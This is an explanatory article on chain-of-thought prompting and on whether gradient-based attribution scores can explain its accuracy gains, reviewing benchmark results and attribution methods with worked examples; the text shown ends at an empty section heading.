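# Whether attribution methods explain why chain-of-thought prompting improves language model answers

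## Chain-of-thought prompting and the improvement to be explained

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model, a program that continues text, to write out reasoning before it gives its final answer. On some tasks, especially arithmetic word problems, the model is then right far more often than when it answers immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique. Researchers still disagree about why it works, and *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the theoretical basis for the improvement "mysterious".

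Attribution methods, which score each piece of the input for its influence on the output, are one way to investigate why chain-of-thought prompting improves answers. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) computed these scores in small models and found that the scores on the relevant words of a question were smaller but steadier under chain-of-thought prompting. They suggested that this steadiness may lead to more consistently accurate answers. Judging that suggestion requires knowing what the improvement consists of and which models show it.

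### Tokens, prompts and the two prompting styles

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, use the number 1854 as an example: a model may write it as two tokens, "185" and "4". Given the tokens so far, the model computes a number for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. This number is the logit, $z_v$, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

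$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens. Wei and colleagues decoded greedily. Wu and colleagues mostly did the same, but sampled from the ten most probable tokens when they wanted the output to vary.

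A few-shot prompt puts examples before the new question. In standard prompting, each example is a question and its answer, and chain-of-thought prompting adds a few sentences of reasoning before each answer. Chain-of-thought prompting can also be done without examples. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kojima and colleagues (2022) found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" helps on many benchmarks, though often less than examples written for the task.

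In one of Wei and colleagues' toy tasks, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not. A question of this kind would be, "A coin is heads up. Ana flips it. Ben leaves it alone. Is it still heads up?"

| | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Question, then answer | Question, then reasoning, then answer |
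| What the model writes for the new question | "The answer is no." | "Ana flipped the coin and Ben did not. That is one flip, an odd number, so the coin now shows tails. The answer is no." |

The words between the question and the final answer are the reasoning text. Once the model has written them they become part of its input, so when it comes to "no" it is computing from the question and from "the coin now shows tails" together. With $q$ for the prompt and question, $r$ for a reasoning text and $a$ for an answer, the probability of an answer under chain-of-thought prompting is

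$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, r)$$

Under standard prompting there is no $r$, and the model has to get from $q$ to $a$ directly.

LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, answered 49.0% of coin-flip questions correctly under standard prompting, about what guessing would give, and 99.6% under chain-of-thought prompting. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) The task is easy in one respect, since the worked examples lay out the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. But the wording still mattered, as LaMDA scored 77.5% and 71.4% when two other members of the team wrote the reasoning for the same examples.

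### Which models and tasks gain

In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. It raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of the largest GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. On word problems that need only one operation, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without it. Small models mostly gained nothing or got worse. A GPT-3 version with 6.7 billion parameters, for example, fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues observed that smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and they concluded that the gains appear only in models of about 100 billion parameters or more. But PaLM with 62 billion parameters tripled its GSM8K score, from 9.6% to 29.9%, although it slipped slightly on two of the other four maths sets.

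The threshold of 100 billion parameters describes the models of 2022 and is not a general law about size. By 2024, Sprague and colleagues could use chain-of-thought prompting to raise the score of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters from 16.0% to 47.8% on mathematical questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the falling size requirement to better methods and to further training on step-by-step reasoning.

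Wu and colleagues tested three older models, the largest with 6 billion parameters, and chain-of-thought prompting generally did not improve their accuracy. The exception was labeling film-review excerpts as positive or negative, where accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.64, or seven more correct answers out of fifty. The steadier attribution scores therefore come mostly from cases with no improvement to explain.

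As for tasks, Sprague and colleagues first gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers at three conferences of 2024. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On everything else taken together accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.8%. They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves, using an instruction to reason and no worked examples:

| Kind of question | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Gain in points |
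|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (everyday language, several inferences) | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even the modest gain on knowledge questions comes partly from maths. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. The mathematical average probably understates the effect on ordinary word problems, because it includes GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA under either style, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the test could hardly show a gain. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, the gain reached 66.9 points.

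Newer studies mostly compare a model's "thinking mode" with its ordinary mode. In thinking mode, the model writes out its reasoning first because its developers trained it to, whatever the prompt says. These studies therefore don't test the effect of a chain-of-thought prompt, but their results are similarly uneven. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) reports gains of 15.4% on questions that require joining several facts and 8.0% on questions that require keeping a single count. *Post-Reasoning* (2026), summarising an earlier benchmark, lists algorithms, arithmetic, geometry and formal logic among the tasks that benefit, and simple factual recall among those that often do not.

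Some newer results fit poorly with a simple division between symbolic tasks and the rest. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense puzzles, thinking mode raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 points on questions about what a speaker intends, which are not symbolic, and lowered it in several other categories. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking mode helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on fine-grained labelling of emotions, but that reasoning versions of models did worse on average at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Checking for palindromes is clearly symbolic, yet *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking mode made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate at it. That model already did well without thinking mode. Written reasoning seems to help only when a task has several dependent steps and the model has room to improve.

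Chain-of-thought prompting also systematically makes answers worse on some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* identifies three: picking up statistical patterns that are hard to put into words, visual recognition, and learning categories that have exceptions. An explanation of why the prompting helps elsewhere should be compatible with these losses, which count against any theory implying that written reasoning always helps.

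### What the prompt adds when the model already reasons

Wei and colleagues' 2022 comparison of standard and chain-of-thought prompting has become harder to repeat. According to *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), present-day chat models have seen so much step-by-step text in training that they consistently write out steps without being asked. To test standard prompting, researchers now have to tell the model not to reason. If a study adds "think step by step" to a bare question and sees no change, the model may have been writing out its reasoning in both cases.

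In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) included a condition that explicitly told each model to answer without explanation. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, and asked each one 25 times per condition. Among models without built-in reasoning, the instruction to think step by step raised average accuracy by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). It had very little effect on models that reason by design: o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, while responses took 20–80% longer. The results for these models measure the effect of the extra sentence in the prompt and are little evidence about the value of reasoning itself, because the models reason under either instruction.

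Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, seem to contradict this. They tested seven open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on six maths sets and found that chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The paper gives the increases as relative percentages, which makes some of them look very large. The smallest model's 475.4% rise on GSM8K, for instance, was from 5.7% to 32.8%. Others are large in both relative and absolute terms, such as the 32-billion-parameter model's rise from 42.3% to 75.6% on MATH, a harder set. Accuracy also fell sharply in some cases, with one 8-billion-parameter model dropping from 36.7% to 3.3% on a 2024 mathematics contest, or from eleven correct answers out of thirty to one.

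The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Without a chain-of-thought prompt, many of the outputs that Ge and colleagues collected contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, so in those cases the prompt probably restored reasoning that the model had skipped. In other cases, the model produced too much reasoning. On the contest problems, the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs contained an average of 414 instances of second-guessing per problem, and worked examples cut that to fewer than three while accuracy rose from 10% to 43.3%. Both effects bring the model closer to a normal amount of reasoning. A model that already reasons this much, as the ones Meincke and colleagues tested presumably did, has little to gain from the prompt. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* still describes it as unclear whether specialised reasoning models benefit from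 the traditional prompt.

### Three questions, and what would count as an explanation

"Why does chain-of-thought prompting work?" can mean at least three things, and attribution scores bear on them very differently.

It can be a question about averages. For $N$ questions $q_1, \dots, q_N$, the gain is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[P(\text{correct} \mid q_i, \text{chain of thought}) - P(\text{correct} \mid q_i, \text{standard})\right]$$

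$G$ can be large even when the model does worse on many individual questions. It can also rise while answers become less dependable. When Meincke and colleagues told Gemini Pro 1.5 to think step by step, its average accuracy rose, but the share of questions it got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. An explanation of average accuracy does not necessarily explain answer consistency (how often a model repeats the same final answer, right or wrong), or vice versa.

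Or someone may want to know why one particular answer was right. In an example from Wei and colleagues, LaMDA was asked how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after a third go for a swim and another third go inside to eat. It worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went to eat, then answered 12 without subtracting. The answer was right because the three groups happen to be the same size. Fully explaining that answer would not help explain $G$.

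Attribution scores address the remaining question of which words influenced an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the coin example, the word "flips" could strongly influence a mistaken "yes". Using these scores to explain the average gain requires showing that the pattern of influence differs between the prompting styles, and that this difference makes more of the answers correct.

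So an explanation of $G$ has to identify something that differs between the two styles and whose removal, with the rest left alone, would remove the gain. The first half is easy to satisfy. Chain-of-thought prompting also makes the prompt longer and the reply slower, by 35–600% for the ordinary models in the tests by Meincke and colleagues, and nobody supposes that waiting longer makes the answer right. The second half does most of the work. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the gain that depends on a factor is

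$$\frac{A_{\text{chain of thought}} - A_{\text{factor removed}}}{A_{\text{chain of thought}} - A_{\text{standard}}}$$

Wei and colleagues ran a test of this form. They had LaMDA give its answer before the reasoning, which keeps the reasoning in the output but stops the answer from depending on it. Coin-flip accuracy fell from 99.6% to 50.2%, against 49.0% for standard prompting, so about 98% of the gain disappeared. On GSM8K the whole gain disappeared, although it had been only about 8 points. The position of the reasoning text therefore passes the test. The result is coarse because moving the text after the answer removes everything it might have contributed, without showing which part mattered.

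A factor can meet the standard even if there are other ways to reach high accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured Llama 3.1 8B at 46% under standard prompting and 69% under chain-of-thought prompting across 25 tasks. They then adjusted the model's internal state once, just before it began to write, and accuracy reached 85% with a tenth of the tokens. Finding the right adjustment required the model's own reasoning on each question, sorted by whether it led to the correct answer, so nobody could use the method on a question whose answer is unknown. The result does show that a model can give good answers without writing out long reasoning. What produces good answers when the model does write it out is a separate question. To test whether steadier attribution scores do, researchers would make the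 scores unsteady again, change nothing else, and see whether accuracy falls.

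## What an attribution score measures

Attribution methods define a token's influence on an output differently, so the same token can get zero from one method and a high score from another without either result being a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that all of them rest on assumptions.

A language model turns each input token $i$ into a vector $x_i$, a list of $d$ numbers called an embedding, and computes everything else from these vectors. Below, $x$ stands for all the vectors together and $f(x)$ for the single output number under study. In the coin-flip question, $f(x)$ could be the logit of "no".

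### Sensitivity to a small change

The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ lists how fast $f$ changes as each of the $d$ numbers in token $i$'s vector changes. The gradient norm turns the list into one score:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}} \right|$$

This is the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used it, and Wu and colleagues adopted it from there. It measures how fast $f$ would rise if every number in the vector shifted by the same tiny amount, each in whichever direction raises $f$. A common alternative is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it corresponds to the largest shift in the output that a small change of fixed length can cause. Neither norm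 can be negative, so neither shows whether a token made "no" more likely or less likely.

No edit to the text changes an embedding by such a tiny amount. A vector very slightly different from that of "flips" does not belong to any word, and replacing "flips" with "keeps" is a large jump. This helps resolve an apparent disagreement about whether gradient scores are causal. Liu and colleagues call theirs causal, whereas Sarpong and Commey say that gradient methods measure associations unless further assumptions hold. The gradient does give the effect of slightly changing one embedding, which is an intervention within the model. It doesn't give the effect of using a different word, and it doesn't measure causes outside the model.

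### The contribution of a token's presence

Leave-one-out removal measures what happens to the output when a token is absent:

$$S_{\text{LOO}}(i) = f(x) - f(x_{\neg i})$$

Here $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$. Yin and Neubig replace the token's vector with zeros, and other researchers delete the token or put a neutral one in its place. The score is the difference the token makes when every other token stays the same. Scoring every token takes one extra run of the model per token, so long prompts require a lot of computation.

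Gradient times input is a cheap estimate of the same quantity:

$$S_{\text{G}\times\text{I}}(i) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f = \sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{i,k}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. The method takes the slope of $f$ at the actual input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, gives the scores of all tokens. Researchers have also reinvented the method, and according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), those who study the internal components of models know it as attribution patching.

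The two gradient scores can differ a lot for the same token. Suppose a token has the vector $(3, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.2, 0.5)$. Its gradient norm is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$, while gradient times input is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The output is quite sensitive to this token's vector, but the estimated effect of setting the vector to zero is small because the two terms nearly cancel.

The assumption of a constant slope often fails. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which average the slope over a route. The route is the straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, to the actual input:

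$$\text{IG}_{i,k} = (x_{i,k} - x'_{i,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{i,k}}\, d\alpha$$

Adding these values over $k$ gives the score of token $i$. The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the total change in $f$ along the line is the sum of the changes due to each coordinate, and the formula assigns each coordinate its own part. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. If the only point is the actual input and the baseline is zero, the method reduces to gradient times input.

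Shapley values also divide up a total, but they add whole tokens one at a time instead of scaling all of them up together. The idea comes from game theory, where the problem is to share a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens and $v(S)$ the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

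The bracket is the change in output when token $i$ is added to the tokens in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those tokens come before $i$ when the tokens are added in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in output from adding token $i$, over all possible orders. Computing it exactly requires running the model on every subset, which for 20 tokens means $2^{20}$ runs, or just over a million. Researchers therefore usually sample orders or subsets.

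### Attention weights

Attention is the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads. At position $t$, a head gives every position $j$ up to $t$ a weight $A_{t,j}$. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. Leaving out some details, the head then produces

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, V h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the model's current vector at position $j$ and $V$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. An attention weight is therefore the share that one position has in one head's mixture.

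A token with a large attention weight need not have a large effect on the head's output. Suppose a head gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and $V h_j$ is a single number, 0 for the first token and 5 for the second. The head's output is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, all of it from the token with the small weight. Information can also travel between tokens by routes outside any one head, and Sundararajan and colleagues object to using attention as a substitute for attribution because it leaves other routes out.

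In later layers, the vector at each position also mixes in information from other words. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that predicts "time". Two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit. The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes $5 + 1 = 6$, which can't be read from the last layer's attention weights. Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, also cover attention rollout, a method that accounts for this mixing by multiplying attention weights through the layers.

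Attention weights have another limitation as explanations of an answer: they are the same whichever output token the researcher asks about. One set of weights lies behind both the logit of "yes" and the logit of "no". Multiplying each weight by its gradient makes the score specific to one output:

$$S_{\text{A}\times\text{G}}(t, j) = A_{t,j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{t,j}}$$

This is gradient times input again, with an attention weight as the input. It estimates how much $f$ would fall if the head gave position $j$ no weight and left its other weights unchanged. In the two-token example, with $f$ as the head's output, the scores are $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, which match what each token contributes. Every head in every layer has its own set of scores, and the researcher has to decide how to add them up. In later layers, the scores still belong to mixed vectors rather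 than single words.

### A worked example

A function of two inputs is enough to show how the methods come apart:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

Suppose a film review contains the words "dull" and "boring". Let $x_1$ be 1 if "dull" is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $x_2$ the same way for "boring". Let $f$ be the evidence for the label "negative". Either word alone is enough to bring $f$ to its maximum of 1. $f$ rises from 0 at the baseline, $(0, 0)$, to 1 at the actual input, $(1, 1)$.

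At $(1, 1)$, the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 2, well above the cap, so a small change to either input leaves $f$ at 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both inputs, and so is gradient times input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network like this to illustrate saturation, in which an input has already had its full effect and small changes to it no longer affect the output.

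Leave-one-out also gives 0 for each input. For the first,

$$f(1, 1) - f(0, 1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

and the calculation for the second is the same with the inputs swapped.

For integrated gradients, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $f = \min(2\alpha, 1)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards:

$$\text{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\, d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0\, d\alpha\right) = 0.5$$

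By symmetry $\text{IG}_2$ is also 0.5, and the two add up to the full rise of 1.

For the Shapley value there are two possible orders. If "dull" arrives first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and if it arrives second, the output is already 1 and does not change:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.5$$

Again the other word gets the same.

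All of these results are correct. The gradient is 0 because slightly weakening "dull" would not change the label. Leave-one-out is 0 because removing "dull" does not change the label as long as "boring" remains. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are 0.5 because the two words together raised the output by 1 and contributed equally. Removing both words lowers the output to 0, so the zero scores do not mean that the words had no effect.

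Attention weights belong to a particular network, not to the function it computes. Two networks could compute this same function with quite different attention weights, but their gradients and the other scores above would be identical. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and regard it as a basic requirement for an attribution method.

Sarpong and Commey work through a companion case, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, in which the output is 1 only if both inputs are present. At the same input and with the same baseline, the scores of the two inputs compare as follows:

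| Method | $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$: either input is enough | $x_1 x_2$: both inputs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values always account for the whole change in output, but in this example they cannot distinguish two redundant clues from two indispensable ones. Leave-one-out can, but its scores add up to 0 for the redundant clues and 2 for the indispensable ones, although the output changed by 1 in both cases. Bau Lab's notes call leave-one-out "ground truth", which is fair for the effect of removing one word but wrong for the combined effect of the words.

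Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line from the baseline, $x_1$ is the smaller input and determines the output, so integrated gradients assign it the whole change of 1. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because they average over both orders of changing the inputs, and the output rises only when the second input is changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, acknowledge that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

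For chain-of-thought prompting, the zeros in the first column matter most. A small gradient score on a relevant token can mean either that the token has little effect on the answer or that its effect has already reached its maximum.

### Which output to explain

Before computing any score, a researcher has to choose $f$. For a question-answering model the natural choice is the logit of the answer, but an answer can be several tokens long. Wu and colleagues take the first token in such cases. If a model writes 1854 as "185" and "4", the score then concerns only "185", which would also be the start of 1853. *ABLE* (2026) avoids the problem on multiple-choice questions by using the log-probability of the whole option $o$, the sum over its tokens:

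$$f = \sum_{j} \log p\big(o_j \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{j-1}\big)$$

An attribution score can measure a token's effect on something other than one particular answer. Liu and colleagues also define a score for how strongly a token affects the entire distribution over next words, which suits translation, where several continuations may be equally good. Another of their scores identifies the tokens that affect how confident the model is, regardless of what it is confident about.

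Under chain-of-thought prompting, the answer comes after the reasoning text, and an ordinary attribution score is computed with that text held fixed. The score therefore measures only a question token's direct influence on the answer, not any effect the token had by changing the reasoning text.

Then there is the choice between logits and probabilities. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that $p$ is the probability of the first. From the formula that turns logits into probabilities,

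$$\nabla_{x_i}\, p = p\,(1 - p)\, \nabla_{x_i} (z_1 - z_2)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. With the same logit gradients, probability scores would therefore be about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5. If written reasoning pushes $p$ closer to 1, that alone could shrink the scores on every word of the question. Wu and colleagues use logits, which do not have this factor.

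Logits have a different weakness. A token can have a large effect on the logit of "no" without making "no" any more likely, because adding the same amount to every word's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### Why this token and not another

Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores remove this weakness by explaining a difference between two logits. They compare the target $y_t$, usually the token that the model chose, with a foil $y_f$, a token that it could have chosen instead:

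$$S^{*}_{\text{norm}}(i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} (z_{y_t} - z_{y_f}) \rVert_1$$

$$S^{*}_{\text{G}\times\text{I}}(i) = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} (z_{y_t} - z_{y_f})$$

The difference $z_{y_t} - z_{y_f}$ equals the logarithm of $p(y_t)/p(y_f)$, so anything that raises both logits by the same amount cancels out. Contrastive leave-one-out is likewise the fall in this difference when a token is left out.

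For gradient times input and for leave-one-out, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. This doesn't work for the gradient norm. If a token's gradient is $(1, 0)$ for the target and $(0, 1)$ for the foil, both $L_1$ norms are 1 and their difference is 0, but the contrastive norm is 2. Changing this token's vector can easily shift the relative scores of the two words, even though their logits are equally sensitive to it.

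Yin and Neubig's main example is "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continues with "barking". Ordinary scores usually put the most influence on the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the verb is "barking". Contrastive scores compare "barking" with another word, called the foil. When the foil is "crying", "dog" scores highest, because dogs bark more often than they cry. When it is "walking", "stop" scores highest, because "stop" suggests something unwelcome. In their tests on grammatical sentences, contrastive scores also agreed better than ordinary scores with the words that determine the grammar.

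The choice of foil can limit what a study shows. On coin flips and film reviews, Wu and colleagues use the opposite answer as the foil, such as "no" for "yes". On grade-school maths and commonsense questions, they use the correct answer when the model was wrong and compute no contrastive score when it was right. Their contrastive scores on those two datasets therefore describe only mistakes. They also use only the first token of each answer, so if a model wrote 1853 where 1854 was correct, "185" could be both target and foil, and every word of the question would score zero.

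### What to compare the input with

A token's attribution score depends on the baseline used to represent its absence, even when the function and input stay the same. In the film-review example, changing the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ makes "dull" present from the start. The output is then already 1 at the baseline and stays at 1 along the path to $(1, 1)$, so both integrated gradients are 0. For $x_1 x_2$, Sarpong and Commey show that the same change of baseline changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0 and 1.

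Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline for text. They concede that it is not a valid input, since no word has that vector, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero can stand in for an unimportant word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) questions this choice for models that predict the next token. These models never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information, so their output on such inputs may mean little. A mask marker is a better baseline for a model trained to fill in masked words, because the model has often seen it in place of a word. Bau Lab lists an average embedding and unrelated text as other options.

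Gradient times input also involves a choice of baseline, although none appears in its formula, because it implicitly compares the input with zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out. The gradient norm needs no baseline, because it measures only how sensitive the output is to small changes around the actual input. Leave-one-out and Shapley values need a rule for what replaces the removed part of the input. In "Ana buys 3 apples", one can blank out the "3" or replace it with another plausible number. Blanking it out tests whether the model's output depends on having a number there at all, while substituting "5" tests whether it depends on this particular number. For a study of arithmetic, the second test is usually more useful.

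### From many numbers to one

Gradient methods produce $d$ numbers for every token, and in the models that Wu and colleagues tested, $d$ is in the thousands. A norm reduces them to one score based on their size but loses their signs. The dot product in gradient times input keeps the signs but lets positive and negative parts cancel. For a token with the vector $(3, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.2, 0.5)$, the L1 norm of the gradient is 0.7, the L2 norm is about 0.54 and the dot product is 0.1. Scores from different rules are therefore not on a common scale, so comparing two prompting styles makes sense only when both are scored by the same rule.

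The researcher then has to combine the scores of several tokens, either because the tokenizer split one word or because the question concerns all the relevant tokens. Integrated gradients scores and Shapley values can be added, and the sum is the group's share of the total. Adding leave-one-out scores can be badly misleading. In the film-review example they sum to 0, yet removing both words lowers the output by 1. To measure the effect of a group, a researcher should therefore remove the whole group at once.

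Wu and colleagues compare the prompting styles using the mean absolute score of the relevant tokens. Taking absolute values prevents evidence for an answer from cancelling evidence against it, but it also makes the two look the same. If one relevant token scores 2 and another scores −2, the mean absolute score is 2 and the plain mean is 0. The mean absolute score could stay the same even if every token switched from supporting the answer to opposing it.

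A mean absolute score also doesn't show how the relevant tokens compare with the rest of the input. Suppose their absolute scores add up to 3 out of a total of 10 under standard prompting, and 2 out of a total of 5 under chain-of-thought prompting. Their raw influence has fallen by a third, but their share of the total has risen from 30% to 40%.

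## How scores on the question differ between the two prompting styles

Wu and colleagues presented their comparison as a poster at a workshop of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. They chose gradient scores partly because the reasoning texts of small models are often misleading or nonsensical, and a gradient can be computed whether or not the text makes sense.

### The models, questions and prompts

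The main results are for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), and lacked the computing power for anything larger. Each model answered 50 questions from each of four datasets:

- film-review excerpts to classify as positive or negative, half of each
- coin flips, in which two people each flip or do not flip a coin
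- grade-school maths problems from GSM8K
- commonsense questions with five answer options

The questions were chosen to be fairly easy. The maths problems had at most 200 characters, and the film-review excerpts had at least 10 tokens, because even people struggle to judge shorter excerpts.

Every prompt began with worked examples of the same eight questions, whichever style it used. For a review that "loves its characters", the reasoning in the chain-of-thought prompt is that "loves" and "beautiful" have positive connotations.

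The relevant tokens were labelled by hand. In the maths problems, these were mostly numbers and words for operations, such as "increased". In the coin-flip problems, they were the words for the coin's starting state, "flip", and the negation of "flip". Labelling in the other two datasets followed no firm rule. For example, in the excerpt "as visually bland as a dentist's waiting room", the labelled words were "bland", "dentist" and "waiting".

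Wu and colleagues scored all the text before the first token of the final answer, including the worked examples and any reasoning text, to explain the model's prediction of that token. They used the gradient norm, gradient times input, and the contrastive version of each. They left out any question that the model never answered, so the scores for the two styles may not cover exactly the same questions.

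The table shows Wu and colleagues' counts of correct answers out of 50. The reworded sets contain the same questions in different sentences.

| Model and prompting style | Commonsense | Film reviews | Coin flips | Coin flips, reworded | Maths | Maths, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, standard | 16 | 25 | 37 | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-J, chain-of-thought | 19 | 32 | 37 | 35 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-Neo, standard | 13 | 25 | 35 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
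| GPT-Neo, chain-of-thought | 11 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-2 XL, standard | 10 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-2 XL, chain-of-thought | 9 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 1 | 3 |

Guessing would give about 10 correct answers on the commonsense questions and 25 each on the film reviews and coin flips. Only the film reviews show a clear gain in all three models, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. But a model that gave every excerpt the same label would also get exactly 25 right, as two of the three models did under standard prompting. Part of the gain may therefore come from the reasoning text stopping the models from repeating one label. On the original maths problems, GPT-J was wrong 49 times out of 50 under standard prompting and 48 times under chain-of-thought prompting, so nearly all of its attribution scores for maths measure influence on a wrong answer.

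Wu and colleagues also read GPT-J's reasoning texts for two of the datasets. The model's final answers often did not follow from these texts. On the commonsense questions, 23 of the 50 texts contained the correct option, but only 16 of those led to the correct final answer. In one case GPT-J wrote that canned goods belong in a "cupboard", which was option D, and then answered C. On the film reviews, 38 texts picked out suitable words, and 30 of those led to the right label. The standard for the reviews was lenient, since reasoning counted as correct if it picked out the right phrase, even when GPT-J labeled "visually bland" as positive.

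### Smaller scores on the relevant words

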